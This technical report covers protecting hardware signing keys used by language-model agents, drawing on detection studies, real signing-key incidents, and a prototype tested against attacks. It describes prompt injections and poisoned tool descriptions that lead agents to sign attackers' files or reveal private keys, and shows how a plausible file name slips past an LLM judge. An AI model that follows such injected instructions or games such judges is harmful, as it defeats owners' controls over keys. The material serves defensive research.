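Language models vary their behaviour more than fixed scripts do. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 tasks and ran each task ten times per model, with tools that always returned the same output for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tool calls scored 0.87 and their arguments scored 0.69. The score for arguments fell to 0.52 when the request was ambiguous. Most of this variation was harmless, because consistency in the arguments did not predict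 whether an agent completed its task. A detector that flagged every unfamiliar argument would therefore raise many false alarms. The models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer current, so current models may score differently.

The adapter determines how much of this variation reaches the HSM. If the adapter sets the key, the mechanism and the order of PKCS#11 calls, the HSM receives nearly the same commands however the model phrases its tool call. If the assistant can use the whole PKCS#11 interface, the variation appears in the HSM's log. The company can therefore make detection easier by giving the model less control over the commands.

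A detector designed for other software can be unable to distinguish malicious agent sessions from harmless ones. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a rule engine whose default rules suited ordinary servers. The engine flagged every malicious session and also every harmless one, because the normal activity of the coding agent Claude triggered the rules.

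### A test on real HSM logs

At least one study, *HSMLog* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), has evaluated detection on HSM commands. It inserted attacks, designed with industrial partners, into PKCS#11 logs from one industrial site. The five kinds of case were repeated failures on one key, searches through unrelated key handles, use of a handle after its object had been deleted, breaches of the site's policies, and slow, intermittent queries about many keys.

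The HSMLog system works in two stages. In the first, it turns each log entry into a short line of text with the time, session, role, function, key, mechanism and result. A small language model then reads 20 consecutive entries at a time and classifies them as normal or anomalous, and a separate check compares the entries with the site's policies. In the second stage, the system retrieves the relevant policies and earlier records of suspicious keys, and drops alerts with too little support.

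The test contained 15,001 normal events and 100 staged cases made up of 1,572 events. HSMLog detected 96 of the cases, and 98.97% of its alerts were correct, or 96 of 97. Seven general-purpose log detectors found 80 to 89 cases. The largest difference was on cases involving deleted objects, of which HSMLog found 90% and the others 50% to 65%. An exact rule against using a deleted object's handle might do as well on these cases without training.

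These are good results, but almost one event in ten belonged to an attack, far more than an owner should expect in practice. At a million commands a day, one false alert in about 15,000 normal events would mean about 67 false alerts a day. If there were also ten unauthorised commands a day, each counted as a separate case, about one alert in eight would be genuine. That is much better than 1%, but the estimate is based on a single false alert and could be several times too high or too low.

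The staged attacks may also have been easier to find than real ones. The general-purpose detectors didn't have the site's policies, yet they caught 86% to 100% of the policy breaches, so these cases probably stood out in other ways. HSMLog's language model had trained on 180 labelled examples of the other four kinds of attack, so the test provides little evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar ones. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the cases were confirmed incidents and that they tested only one site.

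For the release assistant, a more basic problem is that HSMLog's entries omit the data to be signed, so they can't be used to tell the approved build from the attacker's file. The study also doesn't cover commands from language-model agents.

### Tests on agents' tool calls

Detectors placed closer to the model can also examine file names, documents and tool responses. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this helps. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed a tool's inputs, its outputs or both. The paper reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

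The detector scored 0.64 using only the tools' names, the length of their responses and a fingerprint of their arguments. With the text of the arguments and responses, the same type of detector scored 0.92 and a simpler statistical method scored 0.975, but the simpler method still flagged 7% of normal sessions. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, similar methods had false-alarm rates of 21% to 31%.

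Zavrak also found that the detector caught just 37% of attacks that changed only an input, such as a file path. Replacing the file in a signing request is an attack of this kind. When the training and test data shared the same tasks, the detector without text scored 0.90 instead of 0.64, because it had learned which tools belonged to which tasks. An HSM owner should therefore be sceptical of a vendor's test that doesn't keep the training and test tasks separate.

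Other studies had similar difficulties. A classifier tested in *SilentCall* (2026) flagged 1,116 of 6,826 harmless tool calls, or 16%. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) first looked for statistical outliers among agent runs, without any labelled attacks. This failed because averaging all the steps of a run hid the few bad ones. Comparing each run with the task the user had assigned raised F1, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, from below 0.70 to about 0.82.

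The improvement makes sense because the task contains some information about what the user wanted, while a record of past behaviour contains almost none. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the example of two programs that run the same script in the same way and differ only in the remote service they contact, so a detector that ignores the identity of that service cannot tell them apart. Whether a program is authorised depends on identity and policy, which its behaviour may not reveal.

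### Logs from cloud key services

Companies that keep keys in a cloud provider's HSMs can apply anomaly detection to the provider's logs. AWS records calls to its Key Management Service in CloudTrail, a log of activity in a customer's account. An entry for a signature includes the caller, the time, the key and the algorithm. Amazon's GuardDuty service analyses CloudTrail records and can flag calls that are unusual for the user or account.

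This is useful against stolen credentials. If somebody used the release assistant's account from another country, or suddenly requested 500 signatures, a detector would have a good chance of flagging it. But the entry doesn't contain the message or hash that the caller asked to have signed, so a detector can't use it to identify a wrong file. CloudTrail also usually delivers its records several minutes after the call, which is too late to prevent a signature.

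Most research on these logs covers general cloud activity. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) lists several studies of anomaly detection on CloudTrail. The detector in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026) represents each event by features such as account, resource, service and action. Evidence on how well such detectors recognise misuse of a signing key is still lacking.

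### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks have faced a similar problem with payment instructions. In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. They sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions to transfer almost $1 billion from the bank's account. The messages passed authentication because the thieves had taken over the bank's access to SWIFT.

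The New York Fed carried out five of the instructions, worth $101 million. A bank that handled one of these transfers queried the misspelled name of the recipient, and Bangladesh recovered that $20 million. The other $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The Fed held back the remaining 30 instructions, which covered most of the money, reportedly because the address of the Philippine branch contained the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list. The match was a false alarm from a check meant to find sanctioned parties, not unauthorised instructions.

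A model of the bank's normal payments could have flagged the instructions on better grounds. The number of instructions was unusual, and several of the recipients were private individuals, whom central banks rarely pay. But the thieves had installed malware that hid their messages from the bank's staff, so a detector that relied on the bank's own records might have missed them.

SWIFT later introduced daily reports that reach a bank through a separate channel, and in 2018 it introduced Payment Controls. A bank can use this service to set limits on times, amounts and recipients, and to look for payments outside its usual pattern. SWIFT can then alert the bank or hold the payment before delivering it. This works better for payments than it would for software releases, because a payment message contains the amount and recipient, whereas an HSM signing a release may receive only a hash.

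### Blocking, delaying or alerting

In the base-rate example, blocking would prevent 9.9 unauthorised commands a day and stop about 1,000 legitimate ones. It is therefore worthwhile only if the average loss from an unauthorised command is more than about 101 times the cost of stopping a legitimate one. A malicious release could easily cost the software company 101 times as much as a few hours' delay. It is less clear that blocking is worthwhile for a support agent that decrypts customers' records all day. *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that a detector that interrupts every software build will lose its users' trust within a day.

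Alerting is less disruptive than blocking, but it helps only if a response can still prevent the damage. A signature on a malicious release is valid as soon as the HSM returns it. In a padding-oracle attack, an alert after the first hundred failed unwraps would still leave time to respond. Zavrak's detector classifies a session only after it has ended, so it is better suited to investigations than to protecting a release key.

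Some designs block some calls and alert a person to others. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes five rules for sequences of MCP tool calls. Two of the rules block the pending call, for example when an agent tries to send sensitive data it has just read to an outside service. The other three alert a person. Nobody has tested the design on real sessions, and the probabilities in its model are still guesses.

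A detector can also slow commands down. *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, by Somayaji and Forrest, explains that pH, the system that Wagner and Soto evaded, responds to anomalies by delaying or aborting system calls. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also considers waiting before responding to a signal, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. An HSM's owner could apply such a delay to any suspicious command, not only to failed unwraps.

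## How can the layer know what a signature will authorise?

The release assistant's allow-list permits a signature on the attacker's file, and an anomaly detector finds nothing unusual in it, because both examine a hash instead of the file. Signing data whose meaning the signer cannot see is called blind signing. The two requests from the running example reach the HSM in this form (the hashes are made up):

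```
              approved build           attacker's file
function      C_Sign                   C_Sign
key           R                        R
mechanism     RSA-PSS, SHA-256         RSA-PSS, SHA-256
data          7c41e09b... (32 bytes)   e25a1f63... (32 bytes)
```

Only the hashes differ, and nobody can work back from a hash to the file.

Hashes are hard to avoid. RSA works on numbers of a fixed size (256 bytes for a 2,048-bit key), so a signature on anything longer has to start with a hash. PKCS#11 has mechanisms that let the device compute the hash, but the program then has to send it the whole file, which is slow for a large installer. AWS KMS accepts messages of up to 4,096 bytes and requires a hash for anything longer. Even an HSM that received the whole file could not check it against what version 4.2 was supposed to contain.

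Attackers have exploited this at a certificate authority, a software company and a cryptocurrency exchange. None of these attacks involved a language model, but each used a legitimate route to the key.

### DigiNotar, 2011

A certificate authority signs certificates that state which public key belongs to which website. Browsers accept a website's certificate if an authority they trust has signed it. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, kept its signing keys in network HSMs. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report on the break-in at DigiNotar, describes how an intruder obtained certificates for websites he had no right to.

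The intruder broke into DigiNotar's outdated web servers on 17 June 2011 and reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July. He experimented with DigiNotar's own software, at first through its web interface and then with scripts. He first tried to create certificates on 2 July and succeeded on 10 July. By the end of that day he had 283 rogue certificates. He created another 124 on 18 July and 124 more on 20 July. Fox-IT identified 531 in total but warns that the list is incomplete.

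The investigators do not report that any key left the HSMs, and a server could use a signing key only after someone had activated it with a smartcard. The smartcard for one authority that DigiNotar hosted had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout, so Fox-IT could rule out rogue certificates from that authority. Many other keys were active because the servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically, and the intruder could use any of them.

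DigiNotar discovered the problem on 19 July, when it restored an automated test that compared the issued certificates with the back office's records, and the two didn't match. DigiNotar revoked the rogue certificates it knew about but missed one for *.google.com, which covered all of Google's subdomains. Attackers used that certificate to intercept traffic from roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. The certificate became public on 28 August, after a Gmail user reported a browser warning. DigiNotar revoked it the next day, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September.

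The same comparison could have stopped the attack if DigiNotar had made it before each signature. A validation layer would have found no customer order for *.google.com and blocked the request. The layer would have needed its own protected copy of the orders, though, because the intruder had also compromised servers that ran the back-office application.

### Adobe, 2012

In September 2012, Adobe announced that two malicious programs carried valid Adobe signatures. Adobe's *Security Advisory* (2012) identifies them as pwdump7, which extracts password hashes from Windows, and myGeeksmail.dll, a malicious add-on for web servers. The first consisted of two separately signed files, so the attackers obtained at least three signatures. The signatures date from the evenings of 25 and 26 July 2012.

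*Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* (Esler, 2012) quotes Adobe's explanation of how attackers got malware signed. The attackers had probably gained access to another Adobe computer and moved from there to a build server, a machine that turns source code into finished programs. This server could only request signatures from Adobe's signing system. It requested them for the malware through the same protocol it used for genuine Adobe software. Adobe confirmed that the private key had not left the HSM.

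On 4 October, Adobe revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July. A spokesperson quoted in Computerwoche's *Hackers compromise Adobe server, use it to digitally sign malicious files* thought the attackers had first compromised the server in late July, so Adobe probably chose the earlier date as a safety margin. The revocation also affected genuine products, so Adobe had to issue updates signed with a new certificate.

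The build server's permission covered only signing, but it applied to any file. The signing service should also have checked that each file came from an approved build of an Adobe product. Adobe later introduced a manual version of this check. According to SecurityWeek's *Adobe Revoking Code Signing Certificate Used To Sign Malware*, people working offline verified that every file submitted to an interim signing service was a valid Adobe product.

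### Bybit, 2025

Hardware wallets are small personal devices that hold cryptocurrency keys and sign a transaction after the owner approves it on the device. They are related to HSMs but are not HSMs. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a wallet that needed signatures from at least three people. Thieves emptied it on 21 February 2025, taking $1.46 billion according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, or about $1.5 billion according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

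The wallet was a smart contract, a program that runs on the Ethereum blockchain. Bybit's signers prepared and approved its transactions through a web application called Safe{Wallet}. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, explain that the attackers altered this application through the computer of one of its developers. For other customers the application worked normally. When one of Bybit's signers approved a transfer from the reserve, the altered code did the following:

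1. It saved a copy of the transfer that the signer intended.
2. It replaced the recipient, the amount and other details with the attackers' values.
3. It sent the replacement to the signer's wallet for a signature.
4. It restored the saved copy but kept the signature on the replacement.

*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the malicious code disappeared from Safe's cloud storage two minutes after the attack.

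The replacement transaction used delegatecall, an Ethereum operation that runs another contract's code with access to the caller's stored data. The attackers' contract had a function called "transfer", the name of the standard function for sending tokens, but this one overwrote the address of the program that controlled Bybit's wallet without moving any money. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' program, which let them withdraw everything.

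The hardware wallets kept their keys secret and signed what their owners approved. It is less certain what the signers saw on the wallets' screens. Some hardware wallets support EIP-712, a standard for showing a message as named fields, and others show only a hash. Rivas and colleagues compared how the genuine and replacement transactions would have appeared with EIP-712. Both contained long strings of data that people can't read. The most important difference was that the replacement's "operation" field was 1, meaning delegatecall, instead of 0. Even a careful signer might have accepted this, because Bybit had approved a delegatecall for a legitimate token transfer in January.

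Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service with predefined policies might have prevented the theft. Such a service could have refused the delegatecall regardless of what the web application displayed.

### What the earlier checks would have missed

A monitor for key-extraction sequences would have found nothing in any of these attacks, because the attackers needed only signatures. Other checks might have limited the damage in some cases:

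| Check | DigiNotar | Adobe | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow-list for caller, function, key and mechanism | Passes, because the certificate servers normally signed with these keys | Passes, because the build server was allowed to request signatures | Passes, because authorised signers used their own keys |
| Quota | Could have reduced the number of certificates, but one was enough to intercept Google's traffic | Probably passes three signatures in two days | Passes a single transaction |
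| Anomaly detector | Might have flagged 283 certificates on a Sunday | Might have flagged signatures after 8 p.m. | Might have flagged the delegatecall, despite the one in January |

The anomaly detector does best here, but in all three cases the more reliable remedy was to find out what the signature would authorise.

### Hashing the content inside the layer

A validation layer can avoid blind signing by refusing to accept hashes. The agent has to submit the content or the name of a file instead. The layer reads the content into memory that the agent can't change, computes the hash, runs its checks and sends that hash to the HSM. It then verifies the returned signature against the same hash with the public key. This prevents the agent from showing the layer one file and getting a signature on another.

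Safe added a related check after the Bybit theft. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that Safe's server now rejects a proposed transaction unless the hash and signature match the transaction's details. This would detect an intended transfer that carried the signature for a different transaction. But the attackers controlled the web application's code, so they could have submitted the replacement transaction with its matching signature and altered the page to hide it from the other signers.

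If the release manager has registered the approved build's hash in advance, as a payload commitment, the layer only has to compare it with the hash of the file to be signed, as Sambrook and Sovio's server does. Otherwise, the layer can identify the file by computing its hash, but cannot determine from the hash whether it should sign the file.

#### What the signature covers

A signature often covers data derived from a file rather than the file itself. Windows, for example, stores the signature inside the program file, so the hash has to leave out the parts that signing changes. Adobe's advisory lists two hashes for each malicious file, one for the signed file and one for the file with its signature removed. To sign a file, the signing program puts the file's hash into a small data structure with some other details, and the private key is used to sign a hash of that structure.

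The layer has to build this structure itself, because if the agent built it and the layer only hashed it, the layer would be signing blindly again. Building it takes separate code for every format the company uses, and each format adds to the code the owner has to trust.

Each key should also sign only one kind of content. Suppose the layer had a second tool that signed text documents with R. An attacker could submit a "document" made up of exactly the bytes that a signature on his malware must cover. The layer would hash and sign them, and he could attach the signature to the malware. If documents had a separate key, customers' computers would not accept its signature on a program.

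The choice of hash function also matters, because researchers have created pairs of different files that have the same hash under MD5 or SHA-1, two older functions. An attacker could get the harmless file in such a pair approved, then attach its signature to the malicious one. No such pair is known for SHA-256.

### Parsing structured content

When content has a fixed set of fields, each with a clear meaning, the layer can parse the fields and compare them with the owner's rules or records, much as it would check the parts of a command against an allow-list. It then rebuilds the content from the checked values and signs that version instead of the one the agent submitted. This works well for certificates and cryptocurrency transactions, which have strict formats.

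#### Certificates

Certificate authorities use programs called linters to check certificates for technical errors. Since 15 March 2025, the CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has required this check before signing for publicly trusted website certificates. Linters usually expect a finished certificate, which is already signed. An authority can therefore sign the draft with a throwaway key that no browser trusts, run the linter on the result, and use the real key only if the draft passes.

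A linter can detect a validity period that is too long (the limit has been 200 days since March 2026), an RSA key shorter than 2,048 bits or an invalid domain name. These checks prevent many honest mistakes, but they would have stopped only some of the DigiNotar certificates. Of the 531 that Fox-IT identified, 187 had "Root CA" in the field for the website's name, and a current linter would probably reject them because that is not a domain name. But the rogue certificate for *.google.com had a valid name. Among the 333 rogue certificates that Fox-IT recovered, none was marked as able to issue further certificates, and the permitted uses were ordinary ones such as digital signatures.

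To catch a well-formed certificate for the wrong person, the layer needs evidence that the applicant controls the domain. The system that tests this control could sign a record of each successful test with its own key. The layer would then verify the record and compare its domain names and date with the certificate request. This helps only if the testing system is separate from the servers that request signatures, since an intruder who controlled both could produce false records.

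The layer could also look up the domain's CAA record, a public DNS entry in which the owner lists the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. An intruder on DigiNotar's servers could not have edited Google's entry. However, CAA records did not become a standard until 2013, and authorities have had to check them only since 2017. Many domains still have no CAA record, so any authority may issue certificates for them.

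#### Wallet transactions

A transaction policy limits the recipients, functions and amounts that a key may authorise. Suppose an exchange has a reserve wallet that only ever sends ether, Ethereum's currency, to the exchange's everyday wallet. Its policy needs just four rules, and the attack on Bybit would have broken three of them:

| Field | Rule | Value in the Bybit attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The everyday wallet's address | The attackers' contract |
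| Amount | At most a fixed limit | 0 |
| Data | Empty | A call to a function named "transfer" |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

The transaction used in the attack transferred nothing, so a policy that only capped withdrawals would have allowed it and let the thieves take control of the whole reserve.

If the wallet also sends tokens, the data field can't be empty, and the layer has to decode it. The first four bytes identify a function, and the rest contains its arguments, in this case a recipient and an amount. The data in the Bybit attack decodes to an ordinary transfer of zero tokens. This is misleading because the four bytes depend only on the function's name and argument types. The contract that receives the call determines what the function does. The layer therefore has to check the contract's address and the function together, and should refuse every delegatecall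 the owner hasn't specifically permitted.

EIP-712 does not remove this difficulty because, as Rivas and colleagues point out, it can display a transaction's outer fields but not explain an operation nested inside the data field. They recommend a simpler wallet contract that can only send ether and tokens, so that hardware wallets can show each transaction in readable form. Such a contract would also shorten the layer's policy.

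The layer has to check a transaction against its policy before the wallet has enough signatures. Anyone who holds the required number can submit the transaction to the blockchain, as the attackers did in Bybit's case. If a wallet needs three signatures, at most two of its keys can be outside the layer's control.

An exchange that pays millions of customers can't list every recipient in advance, so even a well-designed policy for its everyday wallet has to rely mainly on limits, and a thief can stay within those by making many small withdrawals. A fixed list of recipients is much stronger, provided the agent can't edit it.

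The layer can simulate a complicated transaction by running it on a copy of the blockchain and examining the result. In the Bybit attack, this would have shown that the transaction changed the program controlling the wallet. However, other transactions may alter the blockchain between the simulation and the real execution, and a malicious contract may be written to behave differently in a simulation. The layer should therefore use simulation in addition to the rules on recipients and functions.

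### Checking where a build came from

The software company could also give its signatures some structure. Instead of signing the program directly, R could sign a short manifest:

```
product:   ledger-app
version:   4.2.0
platform:  windows-x64
sha256:    7c41e09b...
expires:   2027-01-31
```

Customers' computers would verify the manifest's signature and check that the program's hash matches the one in the manifest. The layer could require a higher version number than the last one signed, which would prevent an attacker from getting an old release with known flaws signed as a new one. But an attacker could fill in the product and version correctly for his own file. Only the hash would reveal the substitution, and the layer can't interpret it.

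A provenance statement supplies the missing information. It is a signed record of how a build system produced a file. A simplified statement for version 4.2 might contain:

```
file:        release-4.2.zip
sha256:      7c41e09b...
builder:     company-release-builder
source:      main repository, commit 51d0c7
build file:  release.yml
parameters:  none
```

When the release assistant requests a signature, the layer would proceed as follows:

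1. Compute the file's hash.
2. Find a provenance statement that contains this hash.
3. Verify the statement's signature with the builder's public key, which the owner has stored in the layer's settings.
4. Check that the builder, repository and build file are the ones used for releases.
5. Check that the commit is the one the company approved for this version.
6. Refuse if the build used unexpected parameters, since a parameter can sometimes change what the build file does.

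In the running example, the injected paragraph leads the assistant to submit the attacker's file. The layer finds no valid provenance statement for that file's hash and refuses to sign. This check doesn't require analysing the program or registering each file by hand.

#### When the builder is compromised

This check depends on the security of the build system, which was the weak point at Adobe. If Adobe's build server had signed its own provenance statements, the attackers could have used it to sign one for pwdump7. The layer would then have accepted the malware because its provenance statement looked valid.

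SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for build security, has three levels that address parts of this problem. The first requires a provenance statement. The second requires a dedicated build platform to generate and sign it. The third requires the platform to isolate builds from one another and to keep the signing key away from the build's own steps. This prevents malicious code that runs during a build from signing a false statement, but an attacker who takes over the platform can still sign one.

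The company can reduce this risk by building the same commit on two separately managed systems. The layer signs only if the two builds produce identical files, so an attacker has to compromise both systems. Many programs need changes before this works, because a build may include the current time or process files in an unpredictable order, which gives each copy a different hash even without tampering.

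The attack on SolarWinds, an American software company, shows why the second build is useful. In the attack, which became public in December 2020, malware on the company's build system replaced a source file during the build, and SolarWinds then signed the result. A provenance statement from that system could have listed the genuine commit even though the finished program contained a backdoor. An unaffected second system would have produced a different file.

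Neither system would detect a backdoor already in the approved source code. Provenance connects a program to its source but doesn't show that the source is harmless. If the release assistant can also change the code or the build file, an attacker can have it add the malware there and wait for a regular build. The assistant that requests signatures should therefore not have permission to approve code changes.

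### Free-form documents and code

These checks are weakest for content without fixed fields. The layer can extract a few details from a contract, such as the parties, the date and the price, but any other sentence may also change what the signature commits the company to. For example, an attacker could swap "supplier" and "customer" in a clause about who pays for damage, and the contract would still pass a check of those details.

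A file such as a PDF may also contain hidden text or content that changes when someone opens it in a different program. The layer can reject files with scripts, forms or hidden layers, or convert every document into a simpler format before signing. If it converts a document, it should sign the converted version, and reviewers should see that version too.

A second language model could compare the contract with what the user asked for, and might well catch the swapped words. But the attacker may have written the contract's text, so it could include instructions to the model. If the model flags a problem, the owner should treat that as a reason to refuse or escalate. If it finds none, the owner should never treat that as sufficient for a signature.

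No program can correctly decide for every other program whether it will ever do something harmful. Malware scanners instead look for known files and suspicious patterns. At Adobe, a scanner might have detected pwdump7, which was publicly available. It would have been less likely to detect myGeeksmail.dll, since Adobe knew of no public version. Scanning code before signing it takes little effort and is worth doing, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the code contains no new malware.

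Templates can turn some free-form documents into structured ones. If the company's sales contracts are nearly identical, its lawyers can approve the wording once and store it in the layer. The agent then supplies only the customer's name, the price and the dates, and the layer checks these values and produces the document. Contracts that need different wording have to go to a person.

The company can also limit what a signature on free-form content authorises. Suppose an agent signs Git commits with a key that identifies only the agent. The repository can still require a developer's approval before the change becomes part of a release. An attacker who obtains such a signature gets a commit under the agent's name, but customers' computers won't install it without that approval.

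## What did tests with attacked language-model agents find?

A payload commitment lets a validation layer reject the wrong file by checking only its hash. Sambrook and Sovio built this check and several others into a prototype, published in August 2026, and then attacked agents that used it. They found no evaluation of any earlier system of this kind. The only public attempt they knew of, a small community project, passes every request it receives straight to the HSM.

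### How the prototype checks a request

Sambrook and Sovio group their checks into five layers. A signing request has to get through these steps:

1. The prototype looks up the agent's identity in a register, which it loads from the operator's settings at startup.
2. It issues an encrypted session token to a registered agent. The token contains the agent's identity, its permissions, its quota, an expiry time and the user's original request, word for word. The agent has to include this token in every later call, with an authentication code that only the holder of the session's secret key can compute.
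3. It checks that the token permits the operation and that the agent has some of its quota left. In the tests, an agent could read and sign, and had 15 signing calls and 300 seconds.
4. If the operator has registered a payload commitment, the prototype hashes the content with SHA-256 and refuses unless the two hashes match.
5. It checks whether the session is tainted. Taint marking records that an agent has taken in untrusted material. The prototype sets the mark itself whenever the agent fetches a web page, and the agent cannot remove it. Signing requests from a tainted session go to a person.
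6. A language-model judge compares the request with what the user originally asked for, and answers "approve", "block" or "unsure".
7. The HSM signs the content.

The judge runs before the taint check so that it can refuse an obvious attack without interrupting anyone. If the operator has not registered a commitment, the request goes to a person even when the judge approves it.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the session token separately, without a language model. They tried each of four attacks 20 times: reusing a one-time key, altering an encrypted token, replacing the recorded user request and exceeding the quota. All 80 attempts failed.

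Under the taint rule, if the release assistant fetched the issue tracker as a web page, the prototype would mark the session, and a person would have to approve the signature even if the file's hash matched the release manager's commitment. An owner could reasonably let a matching hash override the mark, because a malicious web page cannot change which file the manager approved.

The rule is too lenient about local files. Reading one never sets the taint mark, because Sambrook and Sovio assume that the operator controls the folders the agent can read. But a local file may contain an email from a stranger. The agents in the main attack test read their documents and emails from local files, so that test provides almost no evidence about taint marking.

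### Injected instructions

The main test used AgentDojo's injection template and paired each of four attacker goals with each of three ordinary signing tasks, making 12 combinations. Three models with publicly available weights (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) each ran every combination four times without the checks and four times with them, for a total of 144 trials in each condition.

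| Attacker's goal | Trials | Successes without the checks | Successes with the checks | What stopped the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a different file signed | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | Hash comparison |
| Get another file signed before the user's task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | Hash comparison |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | No key file to read |
| All goals | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

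For zero successes in 144 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs up to 2.6%.

In the key-theft trials, Sambrook and Sovio changed the server as well as the checks. Without the checks, the agent used an ordinary file server that held the private key in a file, while with them it used the signing server, which had no such file. Where the agent could request signatures both with and without the checks, attacks succeeded in 18 of the 108 trials without them (16.7%). This is the better estimate of the attack success rate for an HSM without screening.

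Even the 18.1% figure depends heavily on the choice of models. Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong file in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong file once in 24 trials and revealed the key in 6 of 12. Attacks on gpt-oss-120b succeeded 14.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% in an earlier run through a different hosting service. A fourth model, Minimax-M27, obeyed only one of 48 injections. Sambrook and Sovio left it out of the total because it gave the checks almost nothing to stop. They also told all the models to follow every instruction without refusing. The 18.1% therefore describes compliant models in a permissive setup and doesn't predict how often a typical company's agent would obey an injection.

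### Why the hash comparison gives zero

Before each attack on a signing task, the operator registered the SHA-256 hash of the correct file. The prototype signs a file only if its hash matches the registered one, so it refuses if the model submits the attacker's file for signing.

This step doesn't detect attacks. It would refuse a model's accidental error in the same way, and the result would have been 0% even if the models had followed every injected instruction. Sambrook and Sovio make the same distinction and base the claim on code inspection and ordinary software tests.

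The comparison either works or has a bug, and repeating the same 12 combinations can expose only a bug that at least one of them triggers. The 2.6% bound is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because it treats the trials as random samples from a process that fails at some unknown rate.

The comparison also covers only the content. In two of the three tasks, the user let the agent sign with any available key. An owner with several keys would have to restrict the key and mechanism through the allow-list or include them in the commitment.

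Exact matching can also cause needless refusals. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), agents handled support tickets under a rule that tied each approval to an exact version of the whole ticket. With each of the five models tested, the rule caused three or four refusals because someone had changed a field that the agent had never read. The software company would have the same problem if it rebuilt version 4.2 after the manager's approval and the new file differed only in its timestamp.

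### Poisoned tool descriptions

Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the models through tool descriptions, using MCPTox, a public collection of malicious descriptions. The original texts, which target general tools for files, web pages and email, succeeded in 36.7% to 48.3% of each model's 60 trials. When Sambrook and Sovio rewrote all 32 templates for signing tools, the success rate fell to between 3.1% and 9.4%.

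That drop is not very reassuring, because Sambrook and Sovio then wrote three poisoned descriptions specifically for their signing tools, and these succeeded in 9 of 9 trials with gpt-oss-120b and 8 of 9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though in none with Qwen2.5-72B. An attacker who studies the tool can evidently do far better than one who adapts a template. With a commitment in place, no attack of either kind succeeded, because the hash comparison works the same way whether the malicious instruction came from a document or a tool description.

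A user who asks an agent to "process my inbox and sign what needs signing" can't name the files in advance, and so hasn't approved any particular hash. When nothing stopped them, the poisoned descriptions succeeded in 26 of 30 trials with gpt-oss-120b and all 30 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. None succeeded under the rule that sends uncommitted requests to a person.

No real person took part in these tests. In the attack trials, the requests expired without an answer, and the prototype treated that as a refusal. In the harmless trials, the test program approved the requests automatically. The results show that the prototype held each request for human approval, but not that a person would have recognised the malicious ones.

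### The judge and the file's name

The judge had approved all those malicious requests before the prototype held them back. To test the judge by itself, Sambrook and Sovio switched off the commitment and the referral to a person. The attacker, again using a poisoned tool description, tried to replace the file the user wanted signed.

| User's request | File the attacker substituted | Signed without the judge | Signed with the judge |
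|---|---|---|---|
| Names contract.txt | appendix_b.txt | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Names contract.txt | contract_v2_final_approved.txt | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |
| Names no file | appendix_b.txt | 19 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The judge blocked the unrelated file every time but never blocked the file with the plausible name. In the few trials where the plausibly named file was not signed, the failure had other causes.

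The judge behaved this way because it receives only the file's name. Sambrook and Sovio withhold the contents so that an attacker can't write instructions to the judge inside the document. But the attacker can still influence the name. In the running example, he could call his file release-4.2-final.zip. A stronger model might be more likely to flag such a name, but no model can determine from a name which build the manager approved.

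An earlier version of the test was even less informative, because the judge had instructions to refuse names containing words such as "leak" and the attacker's file was called budget_leak.txt. The judge reduced the attack's success rate from 78.3% to 0%, but it may only have been following a word list.

Sambrook and Sovio conclude from their results that the system's security must never depend on the judge. They keep the judge because each attack it blocks spares a person an interruption.

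### Legitimate work and speed

The prototype refused no legitimate request, but the sample was small. Three models were each given four harmless tasks, once with the checks and once without, for a total of 24 runs. In four runs, gpt-oss-120b read the emails but didn't try to sign anything. The other 20 runs all succeeded, which is the "20 of 20" in the results, but only ten of them had the checks switched on. Ten successes out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true completion rate as low as 72%.

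The fixed checks take very little time compared with the judge or a slow chip:

| | Software emulator | TPM |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks and signature | about 10 ms | about 350 ms |
| With the judge as well | about 1,069 ms | about 1,409 ms |

The TPM takes about 341 ms to produce an RSA signature, so the fixed checks add almost no delay by comparison. The judge adds roughly a second, or nearly two if the model isn't already loaded.

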